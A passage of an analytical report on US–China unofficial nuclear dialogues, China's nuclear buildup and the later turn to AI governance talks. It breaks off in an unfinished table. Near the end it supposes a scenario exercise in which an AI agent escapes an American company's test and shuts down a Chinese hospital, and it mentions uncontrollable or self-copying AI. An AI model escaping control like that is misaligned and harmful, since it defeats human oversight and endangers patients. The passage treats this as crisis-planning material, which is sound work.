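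The evidence so far, mainly the laboratory visits and the arrangement with Russia, favors bargaining over habit as the explanation for China's secrecy. But the most important test of that explanation hasn't happened, because Washington has never offered to limit missile defense in exchange for figures on China's arsenal. Washington would have to make that offer before China finishes its buildup. If it waits and China then publishes a total, it will look as if China kept the figure secret because it was weak, even if Beijing would have traded it years earlier.

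## Could Chinese experts influence policy, and did their room shrink under Xi Jinping?

If Washington offered to limit missile defense in return for figures on China's arsenal, someone in Beijing would have to explain the offer to China's leaders. The Chinese participants in the Pacific Forum–CFISS dialogue were the obvious choice because they knew American policy well. It is much less clear how much they could influence a decision. After 2017, both governments also made it harder for them to meet Americans.

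### How a report could reach the leadership

Yao lists the military bodies that sent people to the Beijing rounds after 2009: the General Staff, the General Armaments Department, the National Defense University, the Academy of Military Science and the Second Artillery. The foreign and commerce ministries also sent officials. The weapons scientists belonged to the military system too. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, where most of these scientists worked or trained, reports to the General Armaments Department.

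Officers and scientists could therefore report on a meeting up through the military, and diplomats through the foreign ministry. CFISS also took the Americans to meet senior officials, including the generals Ma Xiaotian and Sun Jianguo and a vice foreign minister, Dai Bingguo. But neither Yao nor Roberts names a Chinese decision that the meetings changed. Santoro asks whether the participants had connections to decision-makers but no effect on their thinking, and calls the question "most certainly unanswerable".

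The Chinese participants claimed a fairly modest role for themselves. According to Roberts, they stressed at the 2020 workshop that experts gave China's leaders the context they needed to understand changes in American policy. An expert might explain, for example, that "strategic stability" is an old arms control term, not a plan to hold China down. Such an explanation could prevent an overreaction without changing any policy.

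China's leaders often moved first, and its experts followed. In 2010 Hu Jintao, then China's president, said that China might take new arms control measures when conditions were right. Roberts then saw a wave of new work by Chinese experts on what those measures and conditions might be. Their technical depth impressed him, but the expertise seemed confined to very narrow groups.

Chinese scientists had sometimes achieved more than this. Hecker recounts that in the early 1970s Premier Zhou Enlai accepted a petition from prominent scientists to restart basic research, which the Cultural Revolution had pushed aside in favor of practical applications. Some years later Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with little-known ties to the weapons program, invited Harold Agnew to China. Agnew, who had just stepped down as director of Los Alamos, said he would make a second visit only if he could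 see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Yang arranged it, and Agnew became the first Western visitor there. He walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyze. Yang cannot have approved the visit himself, but China's leaders wanted American science at the time, and a well-placed physicist could use that to arrange extraordinary access.

The clearest case of reports from the dialogues changing what an organization did comes from the Second Artillery. According to Li, its leaders began to send professors of strategy after the first observers came home with useful experience. This was a small decision about who would attend the next meeting, and it is the only demonstrated effect of the reports. One participant from the force, Yang Chengjun, argued in *China Daily* in 2007 for more openness about nuclear strategy, writing that "seclusion and excessive secrecy are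 but an expression of a lack of self-confidence." *China Daily* is an English-language newspaper, so he may have been writing more for foreigners than for his commanders.

### The test ban, 1994 to 1996

The best case for influence is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Li, who served on China's delegation to the negotiations, says they showed the importance of US–China nuclear exchanges. In his chapter of Roberts's volume, he writes that expert contacts "significantly benefited" the preparation of both the treaty and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program. But he counts official as well as unofficial contacts, so we can't tell from his claim how much the unofficial ones contributed.

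Formal negotiations on the test ban treaty ran from January 1994 to August 1996, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United Nations approved the text that September by 158 votes to 3, and China signed. Signing was a real concession. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe it as the first time China had agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities.

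They explain the decision mainly by foreign pressure. China was still testing during the negotiations, and Japan suspended its grant aid to China after the test of May 1995. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, near the Chinese test site, lodged formal protests. France carried out its last test in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing. Otherwise, China would also have had to oppose a treaty that most of the developing world wanted, after decades of calling for disarmament. When China announced in July 1996 that it would stop testing, it said it was partly responding to the appeal of countries without nuclear weapons.

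Gill and Medeiros also found "deep reservations" about the treaty in China's military and scientific community. This complicates Li's account, because weapons scientists had been meeting Americans regularly since 1988, longer than any other group in China's nuclear establishment. If they were among those with reservations, years of contact had not united them behind the test ban.

The timing is consistent with both the scientists' influence and outside pressure. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a paper from CISAC, a research center at Stanford University, notes that China promised in October 1993 to help conclude a test ban treaty by 1996. Japan cut its aid a year and a half later, so the cut may help explain why China stopped testing but not why it committed to a treaty. The scientists' meetings had begun five years before the promise, early enough to have influenced it. But the other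 four nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time of the promise, although France later resumed, so China was already under some pressure.

Experts probably mattered most once China had decided to negotiate. Its delegation submitted many working papers and suggestions on the text about verification, organization and the treaty's entry into force. It also joined weekly consultations among the five nuclear powers. China needed people who understood how to detect a nuclear explosion, and its weapons scientists had been studying verification with foreigners since the late 1980s. They could tell their leaders what the treaty would require of China and help write it. That is substantial influence, even if the leaders would have signed for other reasons.

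Li's other example from the period is the 1995 conference that extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sha Zukang, a Chinese arms control diplomat, described China's decision in an interview archived by the Wilson Center (2016), a research institute in Washington. He and others in the field had assumed that China would support extending the treaty indefinitely. Late in the preparations, the prevailing view in Beijing shifted to supporting a 25-year extension. The government changed its position again after its delegation had reached New York, and backed indefinite extension. The specialists got the result they had expected, but a last-minute reversal is hard to attribute to years of dialogue.

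*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a working paper from the University of Maryland, offers another explanation for change in Chinese policy, which is that China's leaders at times believed the United States and other nuclear powers were moving toward Chinese ideas about security. The paper adds that these hopes "have repeatedly been disappointed". This explanation fits the mid-1990s, when the other powers were giving up nuclear testing and the superpowers were cutting their arsenals. It would also help to explain why experts had less effect later, since Chinese experts could honestly report less good news after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

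### The advice that China's leaders rejected

The best evidence against the experts having influence is that Beijing refused the Obama administration's invitation to official nuclear talks. Roberts writes that the Communist Party rejected the "apparently unanimous" advice of China's experts to accept. The Chinese participants assured the Americans that they were trying to build a consensus in Beijing. Roberts says it was clear by 2018 that their advice was "falling on deaf ears".

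This is uncertain because the Americans heard from experts who attended the dialogues and were therefore likely to think such talks worthwhile. Officials or officers who stayed away may have advised the opposite. Some participants may also have told the Americans what they wanted to hear. But several kept saying for years that they favored official talks while their government refused to hold them, and one admitted that Beijing was not listening, which a participant reciting an approved line would have had little reason to say.

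The consequences of refusing seem to have mattered more to China's leaders than agreement among their experts. The experts seem to have been more united on official talks than on the test ban treaty, yet the leaders signed the treaty and refused the talks. Refusing the treaty would have left China isolated and exposed it to more protests and possibly more cuts in aid, whereas refusing Obama's invitation to talks annoyed the Americans but did China almost no harm, especially while the unofficial meetings continued.

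Chinese experts were already unable to bring about official talks before Xi took power, whatever he later did to their freedom to meet Americans. When he took over the leadership of the party and the military in November 2012, Obama's invitation had already gone unanswered for more than a year. China had also failed to follow through on the nuclear talks its presidents agreed to in 1997 and 2006.

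### The missile force comes and goes

Serving officers need approval to attend such meetings, so attendance by officers of the Second Artillery, later the Rocket Force, is a rough measure of what Beijing would permit. Santoro and Gromoll recall that none came to the first few rounds. From the late 2000s they attended but sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Retired officers, and then serving ones, later joined the table, and some gave substantial papers on the force's strategy and operations. Nobody from the Rocket Force came in 2019.

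| Period | Officers of the missile force | Political setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2008 | Absent from the Beijing rounds | Hu Jintao leads China |
| From 2009 | In the back row, rarely speaking | Obama takes office |
| Early 2010s to 2018 | At the table, some giving papers | Xi succeeds Hu in late 2012; Trump takes office in 2017 |
| 2019 | None | Follows the American sanctions of September 2018 |

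Chinese officers' participation grew under Hu and continued throughout Xi's first five years in power. Xi could have stopped them from talking to Americans in 2013 if he had wanted to, but the 2015 Beijing round was among the largest of the series. The Hawaii rounds, however, became rarer after 2014. China also reorganized its armed forces around the beginning of 2016, which may have slowed approvals, though there is no direct evidence of this.

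Santoro and Gromoll describe the officers as attending until the final round, and Roberts and Yao do not mention them being absent in April 2018. The officers therefore stopped attending between the spring of 2018 and the spring of 2019. The main new obstacle in that year was the American sanctions. Santoro and Gromoll think the officers may have stayed away to protest the sanctions, but consider problems with customs and immigration a more likely reason. The Chinese told them that the military would take part again when the dialogue resumed.

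The seniority of the Chinese delegations may have fallen earlier. Santoro dates a sharp decline in the participants' seniority and quality to the beginning of 2018. Washington imposed the sanctions five months after the April round, so they cannot have started the decline if the delegation to that round was already weaker.

### American restrictions

The United States imposed the sanctions on the Chinese military's Equipment Development Department and its director, Li Shangfu, because China had bought Russian fighter aircraft and air defense missiles. The department had replaced the General Armaments Department in the reorganization, and according to Hecker, the weapons laboratory had reported to the old department. The sanctions therefore fell on the part of the Chinese military with the closest ties to the scientists, who had been the most willing to talk to Americans.

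Yao writes that individual participants also had visa problems and were harassed at airports, and that those who did enter the country faced new security restrictions and worried about their personal safety. Li reports similar trouble at the border and asks for a "political assurance" that the nuclear dialogues are legal, even though the Pentagon paid for 15 years of these meetings.

Washington's growing concern about Chinese espionage helps explain the scrutiny, but the experts it was discouraging were some of its best sources on Chinese nuclear thinking. The restrictions could have reduced the delegations to Hawaii. However, neither Yao nor Li says how many people failed to get visas or what happened at the airports, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall in attendance the restrictions caused.

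### Chinese restrictions

American visas cannot explain why the Beijing rounds stopped, since the Chinese participants did not need them to meet in their own capital. Roberts mentions that the Chinese organizers were finding it harder to get approval for meetings there. China said it postponed the 2018 round because of the sanctions, and that may have been sincere. The sanctions were still in force when the 2019 round lapsed, but someone in Beijing also had to decide to halt the dialogue over them.

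Beijing let academics from both countries hold their smaller meeting there in the fall of 2019, but the meeting that would have included serving officers and officials did not go ahead. This looks more like a restriction on official participation than a general ban on talking to foreigners.

People on both sides at the 2020 workshop said taking part carried professional and sometimes personal risks. Roberts does not say which government they feared. A Chinese scholar could reasonably have worried about both questioning on arrival in Honolulu and suspicion at home for having American friends.

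The collapse in relations from late 2017 probably explains more than either Xi's rule or American border controls alone. It made Washington more suspicious of Chinese visitors and gave Beijing a reason to withhold permission. The sanctions are the most likely trigger of the 2018 cancellation, and they may also have kept the Rocket Force away the next year. But Beijing chose how to respond, and its refusal to host was the immediate reason the American side gave up.

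### After 2020

Two later changes in China made contact riskier, although they came too late to explain the end of the dialogue. One was a revised counter-espionage law, which took effect in July 2023. It extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to "national security and interests", which could cover much of what nuclear experts discuss. A scholar can't be sure whether repeating an unpublished opinion to an American counts as espionage.

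Xi also removed the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force that summer and replaced them with officers from outside it. The party expelled the new commander, Wang Houbin, in October 2025. The authorities accused the officers of corruption and breaches of discipline, and gave no indication that they were removed because of contact with foreigners. But an officer needs a superior's approval to attend a meeting with Americans, and a superior who fears an investigation has good reason to refuse. The purges may also have removed people who knew the subject, which would fit Zhu's complaint in 2024 that the officials now responsible for strategic stability lacked a deep understanding of it.

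Unofficial contact has nevertheless continued. The Shanghai meeting of March 2024 took place eight months after the law came into force, and Liu Chong published his account of the meeting in China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's Beijing meeting and the Chinese suggestion of site visits, both in 2026, are some evidence of easing, at least for scholars and for contacts the government wants.

Serving Rocket Force officers are the missing group. Reuters mentioned only former officers at the Shanghai meeting, but this is weak evidence because serving officers do not normally attend Track 2 meetings. At the 2020 workshop, the Americans said that any new dialogue would need the Chinese military, specifically the Rocket Force. If a new Track 1.5 dialogue begins and Rocket Force officers return, their absence in 2019 was probably a reaction to the dispute at the time, as the Chinese said. If scholars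 can attend but the officers still can't, Beijing has narrowed the dialogue by excluding people who told the Americans things they could not learn from anyone else.

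## What China's nuclear buildup says about the dialogues

In 2019, the year of the last Pacific Forum–CFISS round, China had about 290 nuclear warheads, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has an estimated 620. Since 2020 it has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. These figures come from Hui Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources few Western scholars have used.

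Chinese participants had told the Americans for fifteen years that their country wanted a small force and would stay out of an arms race. A warhead count can't establish that they were lying or that the dialogue achieved nothing.

### The estimates

China doesn't publish the size of its nuclear arsenal, so every figure is a foreign estimate. The official American estimates come from the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the latest edition, in which the Pentagon also restates the forecast it made in 2020. Breaking Defense (2025) summarizes that edition's findings on the silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* covers the previous edition. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) provides the main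 independent estimate.

| Date | Estimate or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 290 warheads | Hui Zhang |
| 2020 | Pentagon: low 200s, expected to double over the next decade | Schneider |
| June 2021 | First press report of more than 100 new silos; independent researchers reveal hundreds that year | Santoro |
| 2024 | Pentagon: over 1,000 warheads by 2030, with no mention of its earlier forecast of 1,500 by 2035; 400 intercontinental missiles and 550 launchers | Federation of American Scientists |
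| December 2025 | Pentagon: low 600s through 2024, slower production, still over 1,000 by 2030 | Schneider |
| December 2025 | Pentagon: missiles probably in more than 100 of the new silos | Breaking Defense |
| July 2026 | About 620 warheads by the Arms Control Association's count | Mint |
| July 2026 | About 600 warheads | Kristensen and colleagues |

The arsenal has roughly doubled if measured from the independent figure of 290, or roughly tripled if measured from the Pentagon's figure in the low 200s.

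Growth has also slowed. The Pentagon earlier estimated growth of about 100 warheads a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025. At that pace, China would have about 720 warheads at the end of 2030. To reach 1,000 by then, it would have to add 76 a year. The head of US defense intelligence, James Adams, still expects about 400 more within five years, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026). The Pentagon has not explained the slowdown, and Schneider asks how it fits with a "massive nuclear expansion".

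China has far fewer warheads than the United States, whose military stockpile is about 3,700. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Trump predicted that the Chinese would "catch us within 10 years", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. To do so, China would have to add more than 300 warheads a year, about three times its pace in the early 2020s.

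China's nuclear forces have changed in kind as well as in number. China is completing a triad of nuclear weapons on land, submarines and aircraft. Kristensen and colleagues believe that the missile a Chinese submarine fired into the Pacific in July 2026 was a JL-2. A JL-2 fired from near the Chinese coast could hit Alaska or Hawaii but not the US mainland. The Pentagon estimates that China has already replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3.

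China is also moving toward launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the first warheads land. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's findings, China takes 90 seconds to detect an intercontinental missile and three to four minutes to raise an alert. It is unclear how far this shift has gone. SIPRI thinks only about 34 Chinese warheads are deployed and the rest are in storage. If SIPRI and the Pentagon are both right, most of the missiles in the new silos have no warheads and could not be used in a launch on warning.

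### What the Chinese participants had said

Roberts recalls that in the early rounds the Chinese participants described their forces as "lean and effective" and said their military planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating. In 2008 they reported that their leaders preferred improving their weapons to building many more. Li wrote in 2020 that China had no plan to seek parity.

The reassurances continued until the dialogues ended. At the smaller unofficial meeting in Beijing in October 2019, several Chinese experts said that both countries should try to keep the nuclear relationship out of their wider rivalry. According to Santoro, Beijing had also given assurances that Xi Jinping's military reforms would not change its reliance on a small, purely retaliatory arsenal.

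But the Chinese participants also warned that American missile defenses and precise conventional weapons could together leave China unable to retaliate, and that defenses lead the other side to build more missiles. In Santoro's summary, they held that China was building only what it needed to remain able to retaliate as American forces changed. This implied that China would need more if American forces improved, though the participants gave no number or date.

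The promise of a minimum force is compatible with the warning of a larger one, because the minimum depends on the opponent's forces. In the example of countries A and B, suppose one in ten of B's missiles survives A's first strike and A's defense can stop five. B then needs 60 missiles to get one through. If A's conventional weapons improve so that only one in twenty survives, B needs 120. If A also doubles the number of missiles its defense can stop, B needs 220. B's planners could honestly call each of these numbers the minimum.

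Hui Zhang's history suggests that Chinese leaders have long reasoned this way. In the 1980s they judged their force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building. That force could barely have hit back at the United States, but the two countries were then close to being allies. After 2011 Chinese leaders began to treat the United States as the main threat, and by the same standard the old force was no longer enough.

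China's foreign ministry still says the country keeps its forces at the "minimum level" its security requires, according to Digi24's *Problema celor trei corpuri*. That phrase fits both 200 warheads and 600, so the Americans could infer very little from it about how many China would build.

### Did the participants mislead the Americans?

The most damaging evidence against the dialogues is the timing of the buildup. Hui Zhang concludes that China settled the scale of its new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Actualno.com (2026), a Bulgarian site summarizing a New York Times report, also dates the start of the expansion to about a decade ago.

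The dialogue was then close to its peak, and weapons scientists and missile force officers attended. At the 2016 round, Chinese participants said the military was working out how far American and Russian arsenals would have to fall before China could negotiate. If Hui Zhang is right, China was planning a much larger force at about the same time. Some of the officers and scientists were probably in a position to know part of this, but none seems to have told the Americans.

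But they were withholding information, and they openly defended this as necessary. Yao writes that the Americans wanted China to declare a cap on its arsenal, and China never did. Someone trying to deceive the Americans could have given them a reassuringly low number. The claim that China was not seeking parity has also held up so far. In 2020, months before the first public report on the silos, Yao wrote that nuclear weapons were becoming more important in the relationship "as China expands its arsenal".

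The assurance about Xi's reforms is harder to defend. An arsenal of 620 is still small next to the American one, but the change since 2019 hardly looks like continuity. Launch on warning is a clearer departure from what the participants had described, because China would no longer wait to absorb a first strike. China could still say that it was keeping its no-first-use pledge, since the other side would have fired first, but if the warning were false, China would have started a nuclear war.

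### Experts who may not have known

Many of the Chinese participants may simply have been wrong about their country's nuclear strategy. Roberts writes that China's experts regarded the strategy as deeply ingrained and likely to last. By 2020 he had the impression that party leaders were newly involved and were testing ideas about "how much is enough?" outside the traditional mainstream. He also found that the experts were sometimes unsympathetic to their leaders' worst-case thinking.

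This fits what the Americans had already seen when Beijing rejected the experts' advice on official talks. If Xi and a few generals decided on a larger force while reorganizing the military, a university professor had no reliable way to find out. Li could have been sincere about parity without knowing what the Rocket Force had asked for.

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the officers and weapons scientists, because their organizations would have to build and operate the new weapons. The participants had also known about the 2008 review of no-first-use, so they were not always cut off from high-level decisions. Their later writing is weak evidence, because an expert overruled by his leaders would be unlikely to complain in a Chinese magazine.

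The Chinese delegations probably included some people who knew about the buildup plans and some who did not. The Americans heard much the same account from both groups and could not tell who knew.

### The reaction they had predicted

Hui Zhang's explanation of the buildup closely matches the Chinese warnings. He thinks China's leaders feared above all that American missile defenses and weapons able to destroy Chinese missiles on the ground would leave them unable to retaliate reliably. Goldstein also found that Beijing enlarged its force partly in response to American missile defenses and nuclear doctrine, after deliberating for decades.

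The size of the buildup is consistent with this. With 1,000 warheads, China could lose 90% of them and still have enough to make a defense of 44 interceptors nearly irrelevant. The silos would also increase the number of warheads the United States needed for a first strike. Aiming two at each of the 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 it has deployed. It might have to target even the empty silos if it could not tell which ones held missiles.

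The timing rules out some of the causes that Chinese analysts now emphasize. A decision made in 2015 or 2016 could not have been a response to the 2018 American plan for low-yield weapons, the 2019 American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or Golden Dome. It also came before relations collapsed in late 2017 and before the Pentagon stopped paying for the dialogue. These later events may still have affected the pace of the buildup.

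The remaining possible causes are earlier ones, such as the conventional strike programs and the 2013 announcement of more interceptors. These cannot explain the reversal on their own, because China's leaders were already worried about such weapons in 2008, when they decided against a large nuclear buildup, and American forces did not change enough between 2008 and 2015. A political change was probably more important, as Beijing had come to regard the United States as its main adversary. The participants' warnings were mostly about American weapons, so they covered only part of the explanation.

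A simple theory of action and reaction also doesn't explain the slowdown well. Chinese warhead production slowed in 2024 and, by SIPRI's estimate, stayed slow in 2025, the year Trump ordered a much larger missile defense. Industrial limits could explain the slowdown. The Pentagon's 2024 report judged that China would probably have to start producing new plutonium this decade, although Hui Zhang thinks the shortage of nuclear material is less of a constraint than many people assume. According to Digi24, which cites the Wall Street Journal, China has nearly finished a uranium enrichment plant in Sichuan that some American researchers expect it to use for weapons. If warhead production rises again once the plant is running, China probably didn't choose the slowdown.

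Some of what China is building does not fit the warnings. The Pentagon says the program now focuses partly on lower-yield weapons, which do not help missiles survive an attack. They would be more useful for fighting a limited nuclear war, or for threatening one over Taiwan. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 study examines whether China is still committed to its traditionally limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. David Logan, in the 2022 volume that Santoro edited, lists the desire for great-power status as a possible motive.

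China's warnings about American missile defenses may have been an excuse prepared in advance, since a government that wanted more weapons for prestige would have blamed those defenses too. Hui Zhang predicts that the final size of China's force will depend heavily on the defenses and strike weapons the United States builds. Washington could test this prediction by offering to limit them and watching what China does.

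Of the three explanations, a reaction to American forces accounts for the most evidence, provided that it includes the change in how Beijing saw the United States. Even so, the Chinese participants may still have misled the Americans. They warned that China would build more if the United States continued on its course, but by 2016 China had probably already decided to build more.

### Why the buildup does not prove that the dialogue failed

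Nobody knows what China would have built if the dialogue had never taken place. It might have built the same force, or started earlier. The arsenal stayed small while the meetings lasted and grew quickly once they ended, but that timing is not evidence that the dialogue restrained China if China decided on the buildup in 2015 or 2016. The buildup also doesn't show that the dialogue was useless. The Soviet arsenal kept growing for years after the 1972 treaty, and that growth does not show that the scientists' meetings before the treaty were useless.

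The Pentagon paid for the dialogue to achieve "demystification", and the organizers hoped for official talks. Americans did ask about a cap on China's arsenal, so they would have welcomed restraint, but it was not the dialogue's stated purpose. The lack of official talks is therefore a fairer measure of failure than the number of Chinese warheads.

The participants also had no chance to discuss the silos, which the press first reported on June 30, 2021, fifteen months after the Pentagon formally ended the dialogue. This is only a partial defense, because the Americans already knew that China was expanding its arsenal and gave that in March 2020 as one reason for wanting official talks instead, though the public did not yet know the scale. When the silos came to light and the United States had its most important question to ask, it had already given up its main unofficial channel, and the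 two countries' experts were holding only a few meetings by video.

### What the Americans could have learned in advance

The dialogue revealed little about how much China would build and when. Roberts concedes that it did not help settle the American debate about the future of China's nuclear forces. But even with satellites and spies, the Pentagon underestimated the buildup. Its 2020 forecast implied a little over 400 warheads by 2030, and China had more than 600 by 2024.

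The dialogue was better at explaining what might drive China to build. In his chapter of Roberts's volume, Dunn thought it would surprise no one if, on the two countries' current path, China transformed its force in numbers, deployments, early warning and doctrine, and American missile defenses were no longer limited. He wrote this in 2020, before the public knew about the silos and more than four years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. Dunn had sources besides the meetings, including the Pentagon's published forecast, but he had also listened to both sides for years, and he correctly foresaw how their forces would affect each other.

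Washington had reasons to discount China's warnings about missile defense. The Chinese had complained about it since the early rounds while their arsenal grew slowly, and they had an obvious interest in persuading the United States to build less. They also never said how many interceptors would lead China to build more warheads, or how many more it would build. American officials could have used those figures to weigh extra interceptors against extra warheads, but neither government would give the other that kind of information.

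A similar warning now appears in Chinese research. According to Actualno.com, the New York Times reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers and found concern that American advances in AI could make China's missiles easier to find and destroy. American participants in any new nuclear dialogue should treat this concern as a possible forecast of what China will build. They could ask which American capabilities would make China add warheads or rely more on launch on warning, and whether the person answering helps make that decision.

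## From nuclear to AI talks: people, institutions and results so far

Some of the people and institutions behind the nuclear dialogues now take part in unofficial US–China talks on AI, but the official talks have mostly involved others. Diplomats and national security officials held the first official meeting in 2024, and in 2026 the two governments gave the subject to their trade negotiators.

### Veterans and their institutions

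The nuclear and AI dialogues overlap most clearly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Li Bin and Wu Riqiang study nuclear strategy. In 2019 the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (unrelated to the similarly named CFISS) began an unofficial dialogue with Brookings on AI and international security. Yao Yunzhu sits on the center's academic committee, but that doesn't show that she attended the AI meetings or shaped their agenda.

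Fu Ying and John Allen led that dialogue in its early years. Fu, who founded the Tsinghua center, had been a vice foreign minister. Allen, then president of Brookings, was a retired Marine general who had commanded the war in Afghanistan. Neither was a nuclear specialist. In December 2020 they published a joint essay arguing that the two countries could reduce the risks of military AI together.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's meetings in Beijing had a nuclear agenda, to which AI was added. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) summarizes the second meeting, hosted that October by the Grandview Institution, where Zhu works. Besides "fail-safe" reviews, in which each country would check the safety of its own weapons, participants suggested discussing how AI, cyberattacks and space systems could make accidental or unauthorized nuclear use more likely.

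Reviewers might ask, for example, whether software that sorts satellite images could pass a false warning to commanders who have only minutes to check it. The participants noted that a country could conduct such a review without negotiation, a treaty or verification, and would not have to share the results. That makes it one of the few measures that Chinese secrecy does not obstruct, although the United States would learn little about what China had found.

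The group also planned to upgrade the dialogue to Track 1.5, and the Americans were invited to an arms control forum that China's defense ministry was to host in Changsha in 2026. If serving Chinese officers attend, they will discuss AI mainly as a danger to nuclear weapons, but this is a small part of what the two governments now want to talk about.

The roles of CACDA and Pugwash are harder to assess. CACDA's tie to the foreign ministry was useful when diplomats ran the official talks, but it is probably less useful now that they don't. Pugwash seems to have mattered more as a model for AI scientists than as an organizer of US–China AI talks.

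Henry Kissinger attended the 1967 Moscow meeting on missile defense. In October 2023, weeks before he died, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published an essay urging the United States and China to begin talks on AI arms control.

### Companies, scientists and safety institutes

AI companies had no real counterpart in the nuclear dialogues, since governments own nuclear weapons. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met twice in Geneva in 2023 with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation body best known for its work in the Middle East, organized the meetings. According to the newspaper, the American and Chinese governments knew about them.

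AI scientists have their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Leading participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. When the group met in Beijing in March 2024, it proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. The group said in its statement that cooperation between scientists and between governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The scientists were relying on a confident account of what Pugwash achieved, which Rani's study could not confirm.

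Government bodies that test AI models are also new. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2025 Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that a channel for reporting AI incidents would probably need dedicated technical staff. He suggested they could work from existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

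### What nuclear experience is good for

The veterans of the nuclear talks can apply their methods to AI more easily than their knowledge. The Tsinghua–Brookings group has worked on common definitions of AI terms, much as the American and Chinese scientists did for nuclear terms before 2008. Off-the-record rules and attendance in a private capacity are also useful for AI talks, but they protect company employees less, because an engineer who speaks only for herself still can't discuss her employer's trade secrets.

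Scenario exercises may be the most valuable of these methods. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The organizers of the Hawaii rounds had years of practice at such exercises.

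Nuclear veterans could design and run an exercise in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) escapes from an American company's test and shuts down a Chinese hospital. The Chinese players would have to decide whether it was an attack. The American players would have to decide how quickly to admit responsibility and how much to say about the model. But someone else would have to tell the players whether the company could stop the agent and whether the computer logs were reliable.

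That gap in knowledge is one reason to doubt that nuclear experts should lead. Another is that they may treat AI as a weapon. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn have argued that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for governing AI, which is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses. A military framing also directs attention to what the two governments might do to each other. According to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover different dangers: AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

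These critics are right about most of the agenda, but the veterans are still the obvious people to consult about how to warn leaders of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of such an incident should quickly reach both leaders. Few AI engineers know how either country's leaders would receive the warning, or what they might mistake it for.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

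Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second meeting.

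There is no public evidence that the unofficial groups persuaded either government to meet, though they may have helped officials prepare. The company meetings in Geneva took place in July and October 2023, just before the presidents agreed to talk, and Brookings published advice on the agenda in January 2024. This timing is consistent with a contribution from the groups, but both governments had other reasons to act in 2023. AI had suddenly become prominent, and both wanted a successful summit.

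The first substantive result came in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China gave up very little, because it did not have to disclose anything or accept inspections, and it presumably had no wish to let a computer start a nuclear war. The statement did not address how AI could be used in the steps before a decision, such as detecting an attack or recommending a response.

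People who had worked on nuclear dialogue and on AI both had reason to welcome the statement, but the documented route to it is official. The United States, Britain and France made the same commitment in 2022. In May 2024 Paul Dean, then still at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match it, and China did so six months later. Unofficial meetings had also covered the subject and may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing, but the official American request is enough to explain the result.

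### The trade negotiators take over

The next official talks began on September 20, 2026, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

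China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. This was a large change in who was responsible:

| Official talks | American lead | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
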